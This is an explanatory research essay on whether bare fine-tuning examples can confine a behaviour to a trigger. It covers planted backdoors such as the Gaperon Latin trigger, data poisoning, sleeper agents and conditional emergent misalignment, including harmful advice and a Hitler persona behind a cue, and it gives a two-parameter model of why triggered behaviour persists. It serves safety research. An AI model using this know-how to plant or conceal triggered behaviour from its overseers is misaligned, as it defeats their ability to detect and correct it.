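# Trigger-conditioned behaviour as evidence that unexplained examples can confine what a model learns

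## The claim about explanations and the counterexample from triggers

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses they want. This changes the model's internal weights until it produces responses of that kind. Fine-tuning can give a model a tone of voice, teach it to refuse certain requests or make it follow a company's house rules. However, the examples specify what the model should do only on the prompts they contain. Its behaviour on all other prompts depends on how it generalises, which fine-tuning does not let developers control directly.

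Some developers think that a narrow behaviour tends to spread into a model's general conduct when it is taught through *bare examples*, which show the model what to do without saying why. They think a *rationale* limits the spread. A rationale is a stated reason for the behaviour, which a developer can put in the prompt, in the response or in separate training documents. Models with triggers look like a counterexample. A *trigger* is a feature of the input (a phrase, format, topic or setting) on which a learned behaviour depends. Researchers have used bare examples to train models that behave one way when the trigger is present and in their ordinary way when it is absent.

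In a harmless case, a developer wants a model that answers in English, except after the phrase "harbour lantern", when it should answer in French. The developer collects a few thousand English questions, puts the phrase in front of some of them, and pairs those with French answers and the rest with English ones. The questions without the phrase are *contrast examples*, which show the model behaving normally when the trigger is missing. Nothing in the data explains the phrase or gives a reason for the French.

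A real version exists, although its developers planted it during pretraining. *Gaperon* (2025), the technical report on an open suite of French-English models, describes how they scattered 25,600 samples through the training text. Each sample starts in ordinary English, reaches a trigger of three Latin words, and continues in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) prints some of these samples. In one, an English notice about a broadband meeting lists the organisations it is meant for, the trigger interrupts the list, and the list continues in French with schools and libraries. Each model saw each sample once. On 1,000 new documents containing the trigger, the smallest model switched to French 91.2% of the time and the largest 99.3%. These results show that the models learned the switch, but not how often they switch without the trigger.

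### What Anthropic claims

The best-known statement of the view that reasons help is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have and gives reasons for most of what it asks. It defends giving reasons partly by arguing that good judgement combined with a few well-understood rules will "tend to generalize better than rules or decision procedures imposed as unexplained constraints". It adds that training Claude to show even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is".

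Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learns to follow this rule even in the unusual cases where the advice doesn't help the person, the risk they describe is that it will also come to see itself as the kind of entity that puts protecting itself from blame ahead of the needs of the person it is talking to. That trait could then show up in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

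Readers can naturally infer from the two sentences together that a reason keeps a narrow behaviour narrow, but the passage does not quite state this. "Generalize better" is also different from "generalize less". A model that has learned why a rule exists might apply it in more places than its examples covered, if the reason holds there too. The constitution's claim is that the behaviour will better fit the cases that call for it, which sometimes means applying it more widely.

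This passage could be making either of two claims, one much stronger than the other. The strong claim is that only rationales can contain an exception, and a narrow behaviour taught without them will always spread. The comparative claim is that bare examples may contain an exception to some degree, but rationales do it better. The wording favours the comparative claim because "tend", "often" and "risks" are hedges, and Askell and colleagues present the point about broad effects as their current understanding.

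The closest statement to the strong claim is in the post that announced the constitution, where Anthropic writes that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways" if they are to be good actors in the world. On Anthropic's account, though, models need this understanding to exercise judgement across a wide range of novel situations, which is a more demanding goal than limiting one habit to particular situations. In the same post, Anthropic says it keeps a short list of "hard constraints", fixed rules for especially high-stakes matters, because such rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. These are not a pure case of unexplained rules, since Askell and colleagues try to justify them as well. Still, a developer who believed that only understanding can limit a model's conduct would have little reason to include fixed rules.

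Speaking only for himself in a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's two lead authors, also said that models generalise better when they understand the intentions behind a request, and that a bare instruction may lead to rigid or naive application. He called the evidence on how training shapes a model's character early-stage and nowhere near rigorous enough for decisions with such high stakes. Anthropic has run some experiments on the question and reports on its Alignment Science blog that training directly on cases like those in a test can suppress misbehaviour without necessarily generalising well beyond them.

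### Containment, leakage, boundary and breadth

The question of whether a behaviour "stays in its place" is too vague to test, so we break it up using four terms. We illustrate them with invented numbers for the French example. Suppose three developers each train a copy of the same model on "harbour lantern", with somewhat different data, and then count how often each copy answers in French.

| Input | Before training | Model A | Model B | Model C |
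|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harbour lantern", then a question | 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| "Lantern harbour", then a question | 0% | 2% | 85% | 88% |
| "Port lamp", then a question | 0% | 0% | 60% | 65% |
| No phrase, question about Paris | 3% | 3% | 3% | 40% |
| No phrase, any other question | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

*Containment* means that the behaviour is frequent with the trigger and close to the untrained rate without it. Models A and B achieve it. Model C does not, because it has *leakage*, which is a rise above the untrained rate on inputs without the trigger. Its rate rises by 37 percentage points on questions about Paris and by 15 on everything else. The definition uses the untrained rate because a model may sometimes show the behaviour before being taught it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a worked example in which a small model learns to agree with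 a user's wrong guess whenever a set phrase opens the prompt. If the training succeeds, the model's accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%. The remaining 12% of answers are the model's ordinary mistakes, not leakage.

Models A and B differ in their *boundary*, the set of inputs, including variants of the trigger, that set off the behaviour. Model A responds almost only to the exact phrase, while Model B responds to a looser pattern, perhaps any pairing of a port with a light. Which boundary is correct depends on what the developer wanted. A developer who wanted A and got B could add *near-miss examples*, which are contrast examples that closely resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour, such as "lantern harbour" followed by an English answer.

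Security researchers already take measurements of this sort for a different purpose. They study backdoors, which are triggers that an attacker plants in a model to set off behaviour that otherwise stays hidden. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger and measured three rates: how often a model switches with the trigger, how often it correctly stays in English without one, and how often it correctly stays in English after a similar-looking but different trigger. The first two rates alone are not enough to distinguish Model A from Model B.

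The remaining term is *breadth*, the range of behaviours that appear once the trigger is present, which the table doesn't measure. Imagine a Model D with the same rates as Model A. When the input contains "harbour lantern", D answers in French, but it also claims to live in Lyon, quotes every price in euros and steers the user towards French products. The two models would look identical in the table, and both confine their new behaviour to one phrase. Yet D learned far more than the developer taught it, so behaviour can be confined to very few inputs and still be broad when triggered.

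### Emergent misalignment as a measure of spread

Much of the evidence on this question comes from studies of *emergent misalignment*, which is broad harmful conduct that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original finding from 2025. Researchers fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as world leader. Another model scores many sampled answers for alignment and coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of answers that are coherent and clearly harmful. Carlsmith gives a common explanation, which is that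 pretraining teaches a model to predict what a given kind of person would write. Examples of sabotaged code make a bad person the more likely author, so the model also takes on that person's other traits. The constitution's worry about the professional-help rule is similar, but the trait that would spread is milder than malice.

The test suits the question because writing bad code is so different from answering questions about world leadership that a high rate of harmful answers almost certainly means the behaviour has spread beyond what the model was trained on. However, the test has only eight questions and detects only harmful conduct, so a model that had become generally timid or self-protective, as in the constitution's example, could easily pass it.

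In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) combined this measure with a trigger. Saxena trained three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, only on harmful medical advice. The trigger was a request at the end of every training prompt to answer inside a pair of start and end tags, and the harmful answers used those tags. Models trained on such advice without the trigger gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 9.5% to 23.5% of the time. Models trained with the trigger did so 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when the test prompts included the request for tags, and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time when they did not. Unexplained examples therefore confined the misalignment almost entirely to prompts with the trigger, even though the training data had no examples of normal behaviour for contrast.

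The misaligned behaviour was not confined to the trigger's exact wording. In one of the models, the original request for tags produced misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, and two rewordings produced them 11.2% and 10.0% of the time. Containment also depended on the subject. When Saxena replaced the medical advice with risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers without the trigger between 6.25% and 16.25% of the time, which is substantial leakage. Saxena attributes this to ideas like risk and return pervading general knowledge, which makes it harder for a model to separate bad financial advice from ordinary reasoning. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The study is a single-author preprint on fairly small models, and it used one fine-tuning method, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

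The medical models were trained on bad medical advice, but when test prompts included the tags, they gave misaligned answers to questions about boredom and political power. Dubiński and colleagues call this pattern *conditional misalignment*, emergent misalignment that shows only when the prompt shares features with the training data, and they stress that the conditional behaviour "is not itself narrow". They describe an earlier study in which a model was trained on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer. All 90 were paired with a formatting instruction. The model acted normally and identified itself as ChatGPT unless the formatting was present, in which case it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. These models are good evidence against the idea that unexplained training must spread to all inputs. They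 are much weaker evidence against the constitution's remark about broad effects, because broad effects did occur when the trigger was present.

### The counterargument in premises

The case against the claim about explanations can now be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Bare examples taught the model its triggered behaviour.
2. The behaviour is rare when the trigger is absent.
3. It remains confined in this way after further training.
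4. Real safety exceptions resemble triggered behaviours closely enough for the result to carry over.

If all four hold, developers can confine a safety exception without explaining it, and the strong claim is false. This would not refute the comparative claim. Refuting that would require training two sets of models on the same exception, one with reasons and one without, and finding that the reasons made no difference to leakage or breadth. Most trigger experiments include only models trained without reasons.

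The premise about bare examples fails wherever a reason got into the training data unnoticed. Some experiments include the model's written reasoning in the training responses, and that reasoning often gives an innocent explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. Others use *inoculation prompting*, where researchers add an instruction during training that requests or excuses an unwanted behaviour, then remove it at test time. If that instruction turns out to work as a trigger, the model has not learned from bare examples, because the trigger is itself a sort of rationale. The Gaperon case avoids this problem because its trigger is three Latin words that give no reason for the behaviour. Saxena's request for tags mostly avoids it too, since it asks for a format and doesn't justify bad advice.

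Leakage would refute the claim that the behaviour is rare without the trigger, and the financial models are an example. The claim can also fail more subtly, because it assumes that the researcher knows what the trigger is, and the model may have learned to respond to a different feature. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. A researcher who had tested only the generic questions would have reported a safe model, and one who thought the trigger was "a request for a fish recipe" would have had to call the fishing-trip answers leakage. How the trigger is defined doesn't change these rates, but it does change which answers count as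 leakage. The reliability of a containment claim therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers have tested inputs near the trigger's boundary.

Further training could undo confinement by erasing the triggered behaviour, which leaves nothing to confine, or by spreading it to inputs without the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues cite the 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave maliciously when a trigger is present, as evidence that such behaviour can survive several kinds of later safety training under some conditions. This evidence concerns erasure, but the counterargument depends just as much on how often the behaviour appears without the trigger, which an experimenter has to measure again after the extra training.

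The similarity between triggers and safety exceptions is the hardest premise to defend. Checking whether a prompt contains a set phrase takes no judgement. The constitution's own example is a rule to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, except where that is not in the person's interest. No set phrase marks that exception, so a model can apply it only by working out what the person needs, often in situations that no training example covered. Safety exceptions also draw on ideas, like harm and honesty, that a model uses throughout its other work, and if Saxena's explanation of the financial results is right, this overlap weakens containment. However, the experiments mostly plant harmful behaviour, which may be more likely than a mild, well-meant exception to change the model's whole persona, so they could overstate how broad the effects of an ordinary safety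 rule would be.

Experiments with triggers that more closely resemble real exceptions would be more informative than further experiments with odd phrases. The premise would fail if unexplained examples could confine a behaviour to a phrase or format but regularly failed to confine one to a topic or a judgement about the user's situation. It would gain considerable support if the behaviour stayed confined as triggers became less like fixed strings of words and more like conditions the model has to interpret.

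## Why training can tie a behaviour to a trigger: a simple model and measurements inside networks

Fine-tuning lowers a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the responses in its training data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on fish recipes that contain poison. The model can lower its loss by becoming more inclined to harm people, either whatever they ask or only when fish come up. Every example contains fish, so the training data doesn't distinguish between these two changes.

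Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning usually both shifts the model's overall tendencies and teaches it tendencies that depend on features of the context. They point to the original insecure-code experiment, where GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and to 65% of the same questions once researchers had reworded them to evoke coding. The 20% reflects the general shift, and the increase to 65% reflects the dependence on context.

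Whether a behaviour stays contained therefore depends on how training divides the change between these two routes. A calculation with only two adjustable numbers illustrates some of what affects the division. Its numbers are invented, so it is not a finding about any real network.

### A model with two parameters

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, −5 to 0.7% and +3 to 95%. Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour on a given input are

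log-odds = *b* + *w* · *s* · *c*

Here *c* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, *b* is the model's general tendency towards the behaviour, which applies to every input, and *w* is the strength of the link between the trigger and the behaviour. The trigger's *salience*, *s*, is how strongly it registers inside the model compared with whatever all inputs have in common, whose strength is set to 1. Training changes *b* and *w* but not *s*, which depends on how the model already represents its inputs.

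Before training, *b* is −5 and *w* is 0, so the behaviour appears 0.7% of the time with or without the trigger. The developer then trains only on triggered examples until the behaviour appears in 95% of triggered responses. This requires the log-odds on triggered inputs to rise by 8, from −5 to +3. The increase can come from *b*, from *w* · *s*, or from any combination of the two that adds up to 8.

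Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, moves each parameter in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. On a triggered input, a small increase in *b* raises the log-odds by the same amount, while an equal increase in *w* raises them *s* times as much. Gradient descent therefore moves *w* *s* times as much as *b*. Because *w* is multiplied by *s* again in the log-odds, the trigger term grows *s*² times as much as *b*. Its share of the total change in the log-odds is *s*²/(1 + *s*²).

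If *s* is 1, the two routes contribute equally to the change. The general tendency rises by 4, from −5 to −1, and the behaviour appears on 27% of inputs without the trigger. If *s* is 3, the trigger term accounts for nine tenths of the change. The general tendency rises by 0.8, to −4.2, and the behaviour appears on only 1.5% of inputs without the trigger.

Contrast examples change this result. Suppose the developer adds inputs without the trigger on which the model keeps to its original rate of 0.7%. The log-odds on these inputs depend only on *b*, so any rise in *b* increases the loss on them. For any salience above zero, training can fit both sets of examples only by leaving *b* at −5 and putting the whole rise of 8 into the trigger term. The proportion of contrast examples affects how quickly training reaches this solution, but doesn't change the solution.

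Suppose the developer used no contrast examples, noticed the leakage, and tried to fix it by training on ordinary inputs until their rate returned to 0.7%. Because *c* is 0 on all these inputs, *w* has no effect on the loss, and gradient descent changes only *b*, which returns to −5. The trigger term keeps whatever it gained earlier, so triggered inputs end up at 27% if *s* is 1 and at 90% if *s* is 3.

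| Salience | Trigger term's share of the change | Rate without the trigger, after training on triggered examples alone | Rate with the trigger, after later training on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 80% | 3.2% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 1.5% | 90% |

### What the model predicts

Contrast examples should confine a behaviour to its trigger even when the trigger is faint. This fits the results of Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to generic prompts were misaligned.

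A trigger's salience should matter most when there are no contrast examples. An odd phrase or a demand for special tags could then confine a behaviour by itself, as the tags did for Saxena's medical models, while a behaviour tied to a subtler condition would spread beyond it. A safety exception that the model has to infer may be much less salient than a string of Latin words, in which case the same number of bare examples would confine the behaviour less well. The developer could still make up for this with contrast examples, provided that the model detects the condition at all.

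Older work on image classifiers gives some support to the idea that salience matters. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models are especially likely to keep a misleading association from pretraining when the misleading cue is salient relative to the feature that matters for the task. Changing the composition of the fine-tuning data corrected much of this bias with little loss of accuracy. Contrast examples play roughly the same role here.

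The simple model also predicts that the more fully a behaviour is confined to its trigger, the better it survives later training on ordinary inputs. When most of the learned change depends on the trigger, little of it appears on ordinary inputs, and for the same reason training on those inputs barely affects the triggered behaviour. If contrast examples were included from the start, the later training would have nothing to correct, and the triggered rate would stay at 95%. This would suit a developer who had planted a useful exception, but one who had accidentally taught a harmful behaviour would have a model that looks normal on ordinary prompts and stays harmful on triggered ones.

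Nothing in the calculation represents a reason, so a rationale could improve containment in this model only indirectly. For example, it might make the relevant condition more salient, or it might describe cases outside the exception, which could work like contrast examples. Explanations may help in these ways, but the calculation gives no evidence that they do.

### What the model leaves out

The exact percentages depend on the training method. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which even out step sizes across parameters. If *b* and *w* took equal steps, the rate without the trigger at a salience of 3 would be 4.7% instead of 1.5%, but it would still be lower for more salient triggers.

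The calculation also overstates persistence, because it assumes that ordinary inputs have no effect on the link between trigger and behaviour. In a real network, the same weights process both kinds of input, and most ordinary inputs have something in common with the trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a network on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, the misalignment rate fell to 0.41% even with a coding cue in the prompt. As the simple model predicts, the conditional behaviour outlasted the general one, though only slightly.

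Real triggers also come with many correlated features. The poisonous recipes in the fish experiment also shared associations with the sea and with fishing, and a model can tie the behaviour to any mixture of these. The calculation treats the trigger as either present or absent, so it can't describe a boundary. If we set *c* to 0.5 for an input that half resembles the trigger, a model trained with contrast examples would show the behaviour on 27% of such inputs, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. Ordinary contrast examples don't prevent this, so a developer who cares about the boundary needs near-miss examples too.

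The calculation also does not address breadth, since it contains only one behaviour, whereas pretraining links behaviours to one another. Salience alone cannot explain why Saxena's financial models leaked so much more than the medical ones if a request for tags is about equally salient in both cases. In that case, something about the subject must have made the general route easier.

### The general shift inside real networks

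In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured something much like a change in *b*. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, others had learned to give bad advice, and others had learned to play a word-guessing game.

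The researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded its *activations*, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions over the first few *tokens*, the words or parts of words into which a model divides its input. When they amplified this average difference and added it to a model's activations during a normal conversation, the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one model trained on risky financial advice produced text about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. If narrow training had affected only the inputs it covered, the average difference should have carried no information about the training data.

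To test whether this constant shift was useful, the researchers removed it from three small models trained on false facts by restoring the original model's activations along that one direction. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models. Predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them, while in the third the effect was no larger than that of a control direction. The shift therefore helps a model on its fine-tuning data but tends to harm it on unrelated text. Training does not penalise that harm when the data include no unrelated text.

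Minder and colleagues also found that the traces shrank markedly when they mixed in unrelated text amounting to only a tenth of the fine-tuning data, as the two-parameter model predicts. In a small Llama model, the same mixture brought the traces down to baseline, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well. The two-parameter model doesn't predict this second effect, because its contrast examples redirect the change to the trigger without reducing it. Contrast examples may also reduce how much a real network learns.

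A model's activations can shift on unrelated text while its behaviour there stays normal, so a shift alone does not establish leakage. This shift visibly changed what the models wrote only after it was amplified. Still, it shows that when all the training examples are alike, training can by default affect the model beyond text like those examples, even when they teach something as innocuous as false facts about baking cakes.

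### A trigger traced through a network

The best internal evidence about the trigger term comes from the Gaperon models, which have a Latin trigger for German as well as the one for French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines whether the trigger works through new parts of the model or through parts it already uses to control its output language. The study covers models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and focuses on *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text.

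The researchers used *activation patching*. They ran a model on a passage with the real trigger and on the same passage with a fake Latin trigger of the same length that doesn't cause a switch. They then copied a single head's activation, averaged over many real-trigger runs, into the fake-trigger run and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. A large increase meant the head carried information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing passages that began in French, German, Italian or Spanish with passages that began in English.

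For each model and language, the researchers compared the ten most important heads on the two lists and found that three to six were the same. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Chance would have given less than 0.01. The models have no triggers for Italian and Spanish, but they use many of the same heads for those languages as for French and German, so these heads are not a by-product of planting the trigger.

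The most important shared head also produced similar output after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The study measured the cosine similarity between the head's average outputs in the two cases. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The values were between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where the value was 0.13.

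When the researchers disabled the shared heads, German continuations became much harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, disabling the heads made no significant difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think this is because the models saw so much French in pretraining that they have other ways of producing it. That is reasonable, but this test still gives stronger evidence of reuse for German than for French.

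These results suggest why a trigger can change the output so completely. The model can already write French and has components that select French, so training only has to connect a phrase to those components. *w* can therefore grow without the network developing new components to produce the output. This may not be true of a behaviour for which the model has no such components.

### A signal that language probes miss

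The same five researchers studied the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model more closely in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). They divide its operation into three stages. In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 layers, attention heads gather information about the trigger's words into the position of its last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers. In the final layer, a feed-forward block, the other main type of component in these networks, converts the signal into a preference for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

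The middle stage was unexpected. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell French from English from a layer's activations. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26. The signal was still present in those layers, since corrupting the activations at the last trigger position in any layer removed about 95% or more of the trigger's effect.

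Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as travelling in a direction at right angles (orthogonal) to the one that separates natural French from English. The evidence for this description is weaker than the evidence that the probes miss the signal. Their measurements show that the natural French direction is poorly defined between layers 16 and 29, so most of the relevant layers have no stable French direction to compare with the signal's. The probes were also fairly crude, since the researchers trained them on only 30 pairs of sentences.

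A trigger could reuse the model's language machinery and still carry a signal that is invisible as language, because the two findings mostly concern different parts of the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes fail. The signal could pass through the middle of the network in its own form and then enter the ordinary French machinery near the end. Kulumba and colleagues take this view and say that their final-layer result confirms the earlier study.

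They disagree more on the details of the final stage. The earlier study finds clear effects from individual heads in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues find almost no component between layers 8 and 30 that actively builds up the French signal, apart from an unstable contribution in layer 17, and attribute most of the build-up to the final feed-forward block. The two studies disrupted the trigger in different ways and measured the output differently, which may explain the disagreement. Because they share their authors and the 8-billion-parameter model, their agreement on the main point is not an independent replication.

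The second study also tested how much the trigger could change and still work. The developers planted three words in a fixed order, which produced a switch 98.9% of the time. Four of the five other orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When the researchers instead scrambled the pieces of the words, only 12% of prompts led the model to prefer French. The model had learned to respond to the three words appearing together, largely regardless of order, much like the imagined Model B that also responded to "lantern harbour". The internal measurements offer an explanation. If different heads recognise different words and the model simply adds their contributions, the order of the words will make little difference.

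Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggered behaviours also use existing parts of the model. The main lesson for containment is that a behaviour can share components with the model's ordinary behaviour and still depend on a trigger, provided the model detects the trigger before it uses those components. The Gaperon models detected the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network.

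### When no trigger marks the examples

Many models that show emergent misalignment were trained without a deliberate trigger. Their training data still shared a consistent feature, such as being entirely about medicine or finance. In principle, the subject could have served as the trigger, producing a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally.

Work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) helps explain why this tends not to happen. As Dubiński and colleagues summarise it, broad and narrow misalignment correspond to distinct directions in a model's activations, and fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to settle on the narrow solution,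 even though it exists.

This is a serious problem for the idea that bare examples easily confine a behaviour. Even if the training examples share a feature that could mark out the exception, the model may not learn to use it, because the general change is easier to learn without a conspicuous trigger or contrast examples. In the calculation, a subject that registers weakly behaves like a trigger with a salience of 0.5 or less, and at least 80% of the change goes into the general tendency. If a developer teaches an unexplained exception using only examples from one subject, it will probably spread to others. Anthropic's worry about the professional-help rule seems justified in this situation.

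But a strong marker, or examples of where the behaviour should stop, might supply what the training lacked, so the result doesn't show that the training needed to include a reason. Zhang and colleagues connect their results to Soligo's group's findings on KL regularisation, a penalty on how far the model's outputs move from the original model's. Applying this penalty to ordinary prompts would limit the general tendency much as contrast examples do, without giving the model any explanation.

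The broad default also appears in models that don't converse. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies a reward model, which gives answers a score that developers use to train other models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, with the harmful answer marked as better, the reward model also preferred harmful answers in seven other domains. This reversal was more complete than when the same data were used to fine-tune the language model it was built from. A reward model produces only a number, so it cannot be acting out a malicious character, although it may have inherited relevant concepts from the language model.

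Models that do converse provide more direct evidence of the associations that the two-parameter model leaves out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for them in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was given identical responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference separately for four unrelated domains. The directions overlapped far more than random ones would have, with a score of 0.51 compared with 0.0008. The model already had much the same internal distinction between reckless and careful speakers whether the subject was code or sport.

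Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations throughout training. This reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The original model therefore already contained directions that could cause general misalignment, and fine-tuning acted through them.

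The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour. Without the shared directions, the model no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give, and the score for following the training fell from 0.902 to zero. This is surprising given the finding that a separate narrow solution exists, because blocking the broad solution might have been expected to push training towards the narrow one. Nadaf notes, however, that both outcomes come from the same alignment ratings, so the loss of the narrow behaviour is not an independent result. It is also possible that giving reckless advice on one subject depends on the model's general idea of a reckless person. In that case, a developer could confine the behaviour to a subject only by controlling when that idea becomes active.

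In one of Nadaf's measurements, the first step of training on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions slightly more than the first step on the same code framed as educational. The difference was in the expected direction in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but it was only about 7% as large as the effect that the two kinds of training had in common. After 375 steps, the answers of models trained on the educational version were no less misaligned, so the framing didn't improve containment in this model. All of these results come from a single-author preprint on one model.

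### Overlap between training prompts and new prompts

If spread depends on what inputs have in common, it should be possible to predict which inputs a narrow behaviour will reach. The two-parameter model is a simple version of this idea. It represents a triggered input by the pair (1, *s*) and an ordinary one by (1, 0), where the 1 stands for what all inputs share and *s* for the salience of the trigger. The overlap of two inputs is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, which gives 1 for an ordinary input and a triggered one, and 1 + *s*² for two triggered inputs. Training on triggered inputs changes the log-odds on each kind of input in proportion to these overlaps, so a more salient trigger makes the change on ordinary inputs smaller relative to the change on triggered ones.

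Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea in real networks, with thousands of features instead of two. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code, and tested them on sets of 320 and 1,414 questions. Before fine-tuning, they found the 128 directions that best described the variation in the model's activations on the training prompts. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation lay within those directions. After fine-tuning, they measured how closely the change in the activation on each test prompt could be reconstructed from the changes on the training prompts.

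The reconstructed and actual changes often had cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9, so fine-tuning had moved the model's response to new prompts in much the same directions as its response to the training prompts. The earlier overlap predicted how similar the changes would be. At layer 32, halfway through the network, it accounted for 83.9% of the variation in similarity between test prompts, compared with only 3.4% for overlap with random directions.

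That figure depends heavily on where the researchers measured overlap. It comes from activations at the last token of the prompt. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, overlap explained 24.6% of the variation at the same layer. At the final layer, it explained 26.3% even at the last token. So overlap is a good predictor in at least one place in these networks, but a developer would have to know where to measure it.

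This analysis also measures the similarity of internal changes, not the rate of harmful answers. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues used activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning to predict the alignment scores themselves, and explained 20% to 50% of their variation. Such predictions can help identify higher-risk questions, but they are too imprecise to establish that a behaviour will be contained.

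Zhang and colleagues interpret their results to mean that models fail to learn where a behaviour should stop when the training examples are not diverse and clearly separable in the model's activations. This agrees with the role of salience and contrast in the calculation. However, their harmful training sets contained no triggers and no ordinary examples, so the experiment shows where a behaviour spreads without either but doesn't test whether a trigger would stop it. A more direct test would train the same model on the same bad advice with and without a trigger, then measure whether the trigger reduces both the overlap with ordinary prompts and the rate of misaligned answers to them. If the overlap fell but the rate did not, that would be evidence against the separability explanation.

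## Experiments that plant a trigger and test with it, without it and near it

Saxena's experiments cover half of this test. They compare the misalignment rates of models trained on the same bad medical advice with and without a trigger, but they don't measure overlap inside the network. Saxena tested whether a model needs ordinary examples in its training data to confine misalignment to a trigger. The earlier study with details of Hitler's life couldn't settle this, because 97% of its data was ordinary. Saxena therefore trained only on 1,247 pieces of bad medical advice, each with the request for start and end tags. Further runs used risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports instead.

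The table gives misalignment rates on the usual eight questions. The last column is for models whose training data also included some ordinary, untagged examples. A dash means Saxena gives no separate figure.

| Subject and model | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Without the trigger, some ordinary examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
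| Medicine, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 13.0% | 0.2% | – |
| Medicine, Gemma 3 (12B) | 12.2% | 1.0% | – |
| Sports, Qwen | 25.00% | 2.50% | 0.00% |
| Sports, Llama | 8.75% | 1.25% | 0.00% |
| Sports, Gemma | 26.25% | 2.50% | 1.25% |
| Finance, Qwen | 40.00% | 16.25% | 2.50% |
| Finance, Llama | 21.25% | 13.75% | 6.25% |
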